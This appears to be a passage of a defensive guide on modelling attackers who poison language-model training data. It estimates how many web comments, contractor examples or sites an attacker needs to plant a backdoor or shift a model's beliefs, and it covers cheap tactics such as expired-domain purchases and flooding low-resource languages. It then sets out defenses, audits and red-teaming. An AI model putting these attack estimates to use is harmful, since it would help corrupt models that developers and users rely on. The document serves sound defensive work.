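A developer can measure the errors by checking a random sample against a trustworthy source. Rechecking 1,000 of the 10,000 labels and finding 20 errors would suggest an error rate of 2%, give or take about one percentage point. But this total would be about the same for random flips and for the attack on the subgroup. The sample would include roughly 20 members of the subgroup. Usually none or one of them would have a wrong label after random flips, while all 20 would after the attack. A developer who records only the total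 would miss this difference, but sorting the errors by subject, source, labeler and date can reveal it.

A developer who finds clustered errors should stop assuming that errors are random, even though clustering doesn't prove an attack. An innocent misunderstanding that reverses every label in a subgroup does the same damage as an attacker who reverses them deliberately.

An audit can't rule out harms that need very little poison. If 250 documents in a corpus of 100 million are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 0.25% chance of containing even one of them. For backdoors, a developer can therefore assume that corruption is benign only if they know that nobody with a reason to attack could have changed the data. That is realistic for a small in-house dataset but not for a web crawl.

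Some signs should make a developer stop assuming that errors are accidental, even if the overall error rate is low. Accidental errors don't usually favor one side, so it is suspicious if most of the wrong answers favor the same company or government. It is also suspicious if a few accounts or newly registered websites supply most of the errors, if supposedly unrelated sources use nearly identical wording, or if errors become more common soon after a source opens to new contributors. If a model gets worse on one subject while its average score stays the same, the data on that subject deserves a closer look. A known campaign to poison training data is also a warning sign, even if none of its material seems to have reached a training set.

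Finding no such signs is much weaker evidence, since a careful attacker would try not to leave any. Web text and raw user votes therefore don't qualify for a benign model even if an audit finds nothing, because strangers can contribute to both and some of them would gain from corrupting the data. Labels from paid contractors can qualify if the developer writes the questions, assigns them at random and rechecks a sample of each person's work, but not if the contractors choose their own subjects.

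## Choosing an attacker model and writing down the reasons

A developer who trains on web text, user votes or purchased examples has to decide how strong an attacker to expect from each source, and no official standard settles the question. NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev et al., 2025) surveys attacks and defenses, but NIST deliberately left out how organizations should decide what to do about them. Developers who look for backdoors directly still have to assume something about the attack. NIST cites a proof that, without such an assumption, nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature of the data.

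### The procedure

1. Split the data by who can write to it. Even a single web page may need splitting, because its owner writes the article and strangers write the comments.
2. For each source, list the harms that matter and divide the required dose of each by the inclusion probability. The result is the number of items an attacker would have to try to place.
3. Compare that number with what known actors have done. A harm that needs ten times more material than any known campaign has produced is unlikely to come from this source. A harm that one person could cause in a week is a realistic threat even if nobody has tried it yet.
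4. Choose the weakest formal noise model that contains the attacker, meaning one that permits everything this attacker could do. A stronger model costs data, computation or accuracy and only protects against abilities the attacker doesn't have.
5. Add a margin for errors in the measurements.
6. Choose a defense that suits the source.

The margin is easier to justify if the developer applies it to each uncertain number instead of multiplying the final budget by ten. For the dose, they can use the largest amount that failed in experiments rather than the smallest that worked, which for the gibberish backdoor means 100 documents instead of 250. For the inclusion probability, they can use the upper end of the plausible range. If they put 1,000 harmless marked comments through their own pipeline and 40 reach the training set, the measured rate is 4%, but the true rate could easily be 5%. With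 both margins, the attacker needs 100 / 0.05 = 2,000 attempts, compared with 250 / 0.04 = 6,250 without them.

If none of the 1,000 comments reaches the training set, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The developer should use 0.3% rather than zero, because a rate of zero would imply that an attacker could never get a comment into the training set, however many they posted.

### What a larger budget is worth

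Planning for a larger poisoning budget makes the defense more expensive, but it also makes it less likely that an attacker will exceed the budget. For a budget *b*, the expected total cost is

*C*(*b*) + *P*(*X* > *b*) × *L*

where *C*(*b*) is the cost of the defense, including lost accuracy and extra computation, *X* is the amount of poison that gets into the training set, and *L* is the loss from a successful attack. The best budget is the one that makes this sum smallest.

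The developer can measure *C*(*b*) by training small models with and without the defense. The price of retraining, which is part of *L*, is also easy to estimate, but harm to users is much harder. The developer can also reduce *L*. NIST recommends treating a model as an untrusted component and designing applications so that an attacker who controls its output can do less damage. For example, a backdoor in a coding agent is less dangerous if the agent can't run commands without approval.

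The hardest term to estimate is the probability, which is the chance that somebody tries multiplied by the chance that the attempt gets more than *b* items into the training set. The developer can calculate the second factor from the inclusion probability and an assumed number of attempts, but nobody can measure the first. It is often easier to calculate how much a defense would have to reduce the probability to be worth buying. If a defense costs $300,000 a year and a successful attack would cost $20 million, the defense is worth buying if it lowers the yearly chance of success by more than 1.5 percentage points. A developer who can't say whether that chance is 3% or 8% may still be able to judge whether a 1.5-point reduction is plausible.

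The formula can overstate the risk, because an attacker who exceeds the budget is outside the guarantee but may still fail. If there is good evidence that a backdoor needs at least 100 documents, the developer can use the probability that *X* reaches 100 instead. A certificate against nine changes would then provide very little protection against that backdoor.

It can also make a larger budget look more useful than it is, because attackers adapt. Someone who learns that a defense withstands 250 documents can place 500. Where documents are nearly free, doubling the budget may hardly change the probability. Counting the budget in something the attacker can't easily multiply, such as contractors with verified identities, is better.

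Some losses can't sensibly be given a monetary value, such as the secret loyalty in an advanced AI system that Forethought describes. For these, the developer could set a maximum acceptable probability and look for the cheapest defense that meets it.

### Example: comments on the web

The gibberish backdoor needed 250 documents, and Graf and colleagues estimated the inclusion probability at 0.13% of crawled pages. An attacker who tried pages at random would therefore have to attempt about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013). Only 3.4% of the pages have comments, so an attacker who already knows which ones do needs roughly 6,500 attempts, about 29 times fewer. To have a 95% chance of getting at least 250 comments included, instead of 250 on average, the attacker would need about 11% more attempts, assuming that each comment survives or fails independently.

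Attackers once sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, so 6,500 comments is not a large campaign. If the estimate is right, the developer has to assume that one person with commenting software could plant this backdoor.

But the estimate combines two experiments that used texts of very different lengths. The comments that Graf and colleagues tested averaged about 50 tokens, and the backdoor documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680. A 1,680-token comment might fail filters that a 50-token one passes, and neither study tested this. If the attacker uses short comments and the backdoor depends on the total number of poisoned tokens, matching the 420,000 tokens in 250 backdoor documents would take 8,400 comments in the training set.

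The table shows how much this matters, and repeats the calculation for belief manipulation at 0.001% of tokens.

| Harm and assumption | Comments needed in the training set | Comments posted on pages that accept them | Pages tried at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, if documents count | 250 | 6,500 | 190,000 |
| Backdoor, if tokens count | 8,400 | 220,000 | 6.5 million |
| Changed belief, 52 billion training tokens | 10,400 | 270,000 | 8 million |
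| Changed belief, 10 trillion training tokens, if the fraction counts | 2 million | 52 million | 1.5 billion |

The mismatch in length is much less of a problem for belief manipulation, because Graf and colleagues used short questions and answers to test both inclusion and the effect on models. It is uncertain how the attack scales to larger models. Their largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, and 0.001% of that is 520,000 tokens. If changing a belief takes a fixed number of tokens, 270,000 posted comments could also be enough for a much larger model. But if it takes a fixed fraction of the training data, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would require 52 million comments.

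A crawl of two billion pages contains about 68 million pages with comments, so an attacker would have to post on three quarters of them to place 52 million comments. The entire Pravda network had published only 15 million articles by late October 2026. A developer can reasonably rule out an attacker who places 52 million comments but not one who places 270,000. The experiments don't show which figure is right, so planning for 270,000 is safer. The damage at this dose may be modest, since fine-tuning removed most of the shift in the largest model.

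Graf and colleagues warn that attackers may find it easier to saturate the data in languages with less text available. If the poison's share of the text in one language is what matters, and a developer has only a billion tokens in that language, 0.001% is 10,000 tokens, or about 200 short comments. At the same survival rate, an attacker would need to post only about 5,200 comments for 200 to survive.

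Rewriting web text with a language model would protect much better against planted gibberish than against claims about rival companies. At the survival rates Graf and colleagues measured, an attacker planting gibberish would have to post about 83 times as many comments to compensate, while one making claims about rival companies would need only about one and a half times as many.

Suppose the developer decides to plan for a million comments on pages that accept them. About 38,000 of those comments, containing 1.9 million tokens, would reach the training set. This exceeds every dose in the table except the last, and certifying an answer against 38,000 added documents by majority vote would take at least 76,001 models. No developer could train that many, so they have to change what the attacker can reach. Graf and colleagues suggest text extraction that recognizes comments and either removes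 them or filters them separately. Removing them also loses useful discussion, but the developer can measure that loss by training small models with and without comments.

This does not protect against attackers who run their own websites. DFRLab attributes Pravda's growth in Common Crawl partly to its sites directing crawlers to their articles. If 5.5% of the roughly 40,000 archived English pages passed the filters, as in Graf's tests, about 2,200 would reach a training set. That is almost nine times the number of documents used in the gibberish backdoor, though DFRLab found no sign that Pravda was planting backdoors. Defenders therefore need a separate attacker model for website owners.

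### Example: forty contractors

Suppose a developer buys 20,000 fine-tuning examples from 40 contractors, 500 from each, and wants to withstand one dishonest contractor. The obvious choice is to assume the attacker can change up to 500 examples.

To certify an answer against 500 changes, the developer needs a lead of 1,001 votes, which takes at least 1,001 models even if they all agree. Each model would train on about 20 examples. The developer must also assign examples to models by an order number that the contractor can't influence, so that rewriting an example affects only one model. Ghitu and Wicker got useful results from 100 examples per model on a tool-calling task. With 100 examples per model, this developer would have 200 models, which could certify an answer against at most 99 changes, or about a fifth of one contractor's work.

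The calculation is so unfavorable because it assumes the attacker can choose any 500 of the 20,000 examples, while a dishonest contractor can corrupt only their own. If the developer keeps all of each contractor's examples in the same part of the data, one contractor can corrupt only one model, whatever they write. Three models are then enough, because if all three agree and the attacker controls one, the other two still outvote it.

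| Dishonest contractors | Fewest models | Examples per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6,500 to 7,000 |
| 2 | 5 | 4,000 |
| 5 | 11 | 1,500 to 2,000 |
| 19 | 39 | 500 to 1,000 |

These minimums assume a unanimous vote. Honest models sometimes disagree, and with three models, one disagreement removes the guarantee. With five, a vote of four to one still withstands one dishonest contractor. To estimate how many models the data can support, the developer can divide the size of the dataset by the number of examples needed to learn the task, a rule of thumb that Wang and Feizi tested on ImageNet. If a decent model needs 2,000 examples, 20,000 are enough for about ten models.

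With only three models, the developer needs to group examples by contractor. If the developer split them at random, each model would get about 167 of the dishonest contractor's 500 examples. Since 90 were enough to put a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, all three models could learn the same backdoor and vote for it.

The questions should still go to contractors at random. If one contractor answered every medical question, grouping the data by contractor would leave two of the three models with no medical examples.

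The guarantee depends on the 40 contractors being 40 different people who don't work together. Someone who registers twice may have examples in two of the three parts, and with two votes they control the answer. An agency manager who can edit the work of several contractors may have the same control, so the developer should put all of an agency's examples in one part. An employee who can edit every file before training could corrupt all three models. The developer also has to trust the pretrained model that all three models start from.

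### Enforcing an assumption instead of guessing

In the contractor example, the developer arranged the data so that the number of examples an attacker corrupted didn't matter, instead of trying to estimate that number. Similar measures exist for other data sources.

| Source | What to count | How to enforce the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Files on a published list | Files changed since publication | Reject files that don't match their hashes |
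| Comments | Comments left after extraction | Remove or filter them separately |
| Websites | Owners | Cap the documents from each owner |
| Purchased examples | Contractors | Verify identities and keep each person's work together |
| User votes | Accounts | Cap the votes from each account and make new accounts wait |
| Stored data | Staff who can edit it | Require signed changes and keep a permanent log |

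Content hashes enforce a limit of zero changed files, but they can't show that a file was harmless when the publisher first listed it.

If an attacker controls a limited number of sources, capping the documents accepted from each one also limits how many the attacker can place. With a cap of ten documents per website owner, an attacker needs at least 25 apparent owners to place 250. The cap has to apply to owners rather than addresses, because one organization can run hundreds of sites. It also excludes much good text from large publishers, unless the developer exempts those they trust. An exemption should end if the domain changes hands.

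Limits on accounts and contractors work only if false identities are hard to create. A signed contract and a bank account in the contractor's name are reasonable evidence of identity, while an email address is almost none. User accounts usually fall between the two, so a developer might count votes only from accounts with a long history or a paid subscription.

Graf and colleagues suggest two weaker measures for web pages. Developers could give less weight to pages that let anyone comment without an account, or compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. These measures make large campaigns less effective but don't set a firm limit.

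### Limiting the attacker by time

An attacker model can also limit when the attack happens. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) let the attacker add or remove any number of examples but limit the attack's earliness or duration. Earliness is how long before the end of data collection the attack began, and duration is the time from the first poisoned example to the last. Both limits assume that attackers can't set timestamps directly, so someone who posts an example in June can't make it look as if it arrived in January.

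The defense trains a new model each month on that month's data and takes a vote among, say, the latest 24 models. A six-month attack can corrupt at most six of them, no matter how many examples it uses. If all 24 agree, no attack of 11 months or less can change the answer. If each model instead trains on three months of data, a six-month attack can affect eight models, because the training periods overlap, and the limit falls to nine months.

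Wang and Feizi tested this by classifying HuffPost headlines into 41 categories, using 191,939 headlines from 2012 to 2017. A vote among 24 monthly models could guarantee correct answers for a sizable share of test headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The vote was only slightly less accurate than a single model trained on the latest month of data, which had an accuracy of 54.1%. The models shared a pretrained network and differed only in a small final layer, so voting required little extra computation. The guarantee doesn't cover poison in the shared network.

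Whether the central assumption holds depends on who records the dates. A website's owner can put any date on a page, so the developer should use the date when their own crawler first fetched the text. That date must be recorded for the text itself rather than its web address. Otherwise, someone could buy an expired domain and fill it with new text that appears to be years old.

Limits on time also do little against patient attackers. Pravda's English site has been growing since 2023, far longer than any attack the HuffPost models could withstand. Few developers could train a large language model from scratch every month. A simpler option is to hold back new web text for several months, which gives researchers time to discover a campaign before anyone trains on its text. The model will know less about recent events, so the developer has to decide how much that matters for the product.

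### What official guidance asks for

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, sets a minimum for the attacker model, though it doesn't give a poisoning budget either. Anyone who uses web-scale data should treat expired-domain purchases and well-timed Wikipedia edits as viable threats, because neither requires much money or skill. A developer who leaves these threats out should have a specific reason, such as a hash check that blocks swapped files.

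Much of the advice is about records. NSA asks developers to verify hashes when they download data, sign each dataset and keep a log that nobody can alter. Whoever revises the data should sign the revision. Before each training run, developers should check the database's certificate, then stop and audit the data if the check fails. These measures help against insiders, who can still add bad examples but can't easily hide who added them. They also help after an attack. NIST describes methods for tracing bad behavior back to the training examples that caused it, and developers can then use the records to find where those examples came from.

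Ordinary crawled pages have no trusted original to compare against. NSA recommends relying on agreement between sources, such as trusting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. This should work well against someone who owns a few domains. It could backfire against an attacker who posts the same claim in thousands of comment sections, because the claim would then seem to have wide support. NSA also advises organizations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it until there are better ways to establish trust.

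Two other NSA recommendations need care. NSA suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" the poison, provided there are few poisoned examples. That makes sense against an attacker who wants to lower a model's general quality, but it is poor protection against backdoors, which clean data hardly dilutes. NSA also says that gradual changes in a model's performance are more likely to come from natural drift in its inputs, and abrupt ones from an attack. Developers shouldn't take gradual change as reassurance, because an attacker can also work slowly and a backdoor may not change ordinary performance at all.

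NIST recommends evaluating a defense's accuracy and robustness together and comparing the alternatives on a single graph. The developer can then discard any defense that is worse than another in both respects. NIST acknowledges that there is usually no mathematically best choice among the rest, so the developer still has to judge how much accuracy to give up for extra protection.

### The written justification

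The developer should write a short justification for each source, so that colleagues can challenge the assumptions and notice when they stop being true. For web comments, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Posts comments automatically on other people's pages, knows the public filtering tools, and can't edit the pages themselves |
| Harms | Backdoors and changed beliefs |
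| Budget | One million comments on pages that accept them, or about 38,000 in the training set without a defense |
| Noise model | Malicious noise, because the attacker adds text but doesn't choose what survives |
| Evidence | Published doses, a test with marked comments, and the size of known campaigns |
| Margin | The largest dose that failed, and the upper end of the range for inclusion |
| Defense | Remove comments during text extraction |
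| Required performance | At most 100 of the 38,000 comments get through |
| Not covered | Website owners, contractors, users and staff, who have their own entries |

The developer can test for the required performance. Letting through 100 of 38,000 comments is a failure rate of 0.26%. If the developer puts about 1,150 harmless marked comments through the pipeline and the extraction tool removes every one, they can be 95% confident that it meets the standard for comments like those in the test. They should then delete any marked text before training. To test crawling too, they can put marked pages on their own website and see whether the crawler collects them.

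Testing a tool on a random sample of pages can miss a weakness that an attacker would look for. In Graf and colleagues' larger count, 85.2% of the pages with comments used WordPress, and the rest used various other systems. A tool that misses comments on a rare system could still do well on a random sample, but an attacker could post only on that system. The developer should therefore test the tool on each system separately, using comments of different lengths.

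A developer can audit each new crawl to check whether the assumed attacker is still realistic. The audit involves searching for websites linked to known influence operations and counting their pages before and after filtering. DFRLab could count pages only in the public archive, but a developer can see which ones reached their own training set. The trend matters as much as the total, since a network can grow from almost nothing within a year, as Pravda did.

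The developer also needs adaptive red-teaming, in which people who know exactly how the defense works try to defeat it. NIST notes that new defenses often look powerful until someone designs an attack specifically for them. In research on inputs that fool trained models, one team used such attacks to get past 13 published defenses. For poisoning, the red team can work with small models on an isolated copy of the data and increase the amount of poisoned data until the defense fails. They should repeat each test with several random seeds, because results near the threshold vary widely. If the defense fails below the stated budget, the developer has to improve it or state a lower budget and accept the extra risk.

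Some events should force a revision whatever the date of the next review. The developer should reopen the justification if

- they add a data source, change a filter or hire a new contracting agency,
- a new study reports a lower dose or a higher inclusion probability than the one they used,
- an audit finds a campaign larger than the budget allows for,
- one person turns out to control several supposedly independent accounts, or
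- the model gains new powers, such as access to payments, that increase the loss from an attack.

A developer who moves from occasional training to continual updates should also revise the attacker model. NIST points out that the people who poisoned Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal all prepared their poisoned examples after the system's release. Training on user conversations every week gives attackers the same opportunity to see how the model responds and try again, so an attacker model written for a single training run no longer applies.
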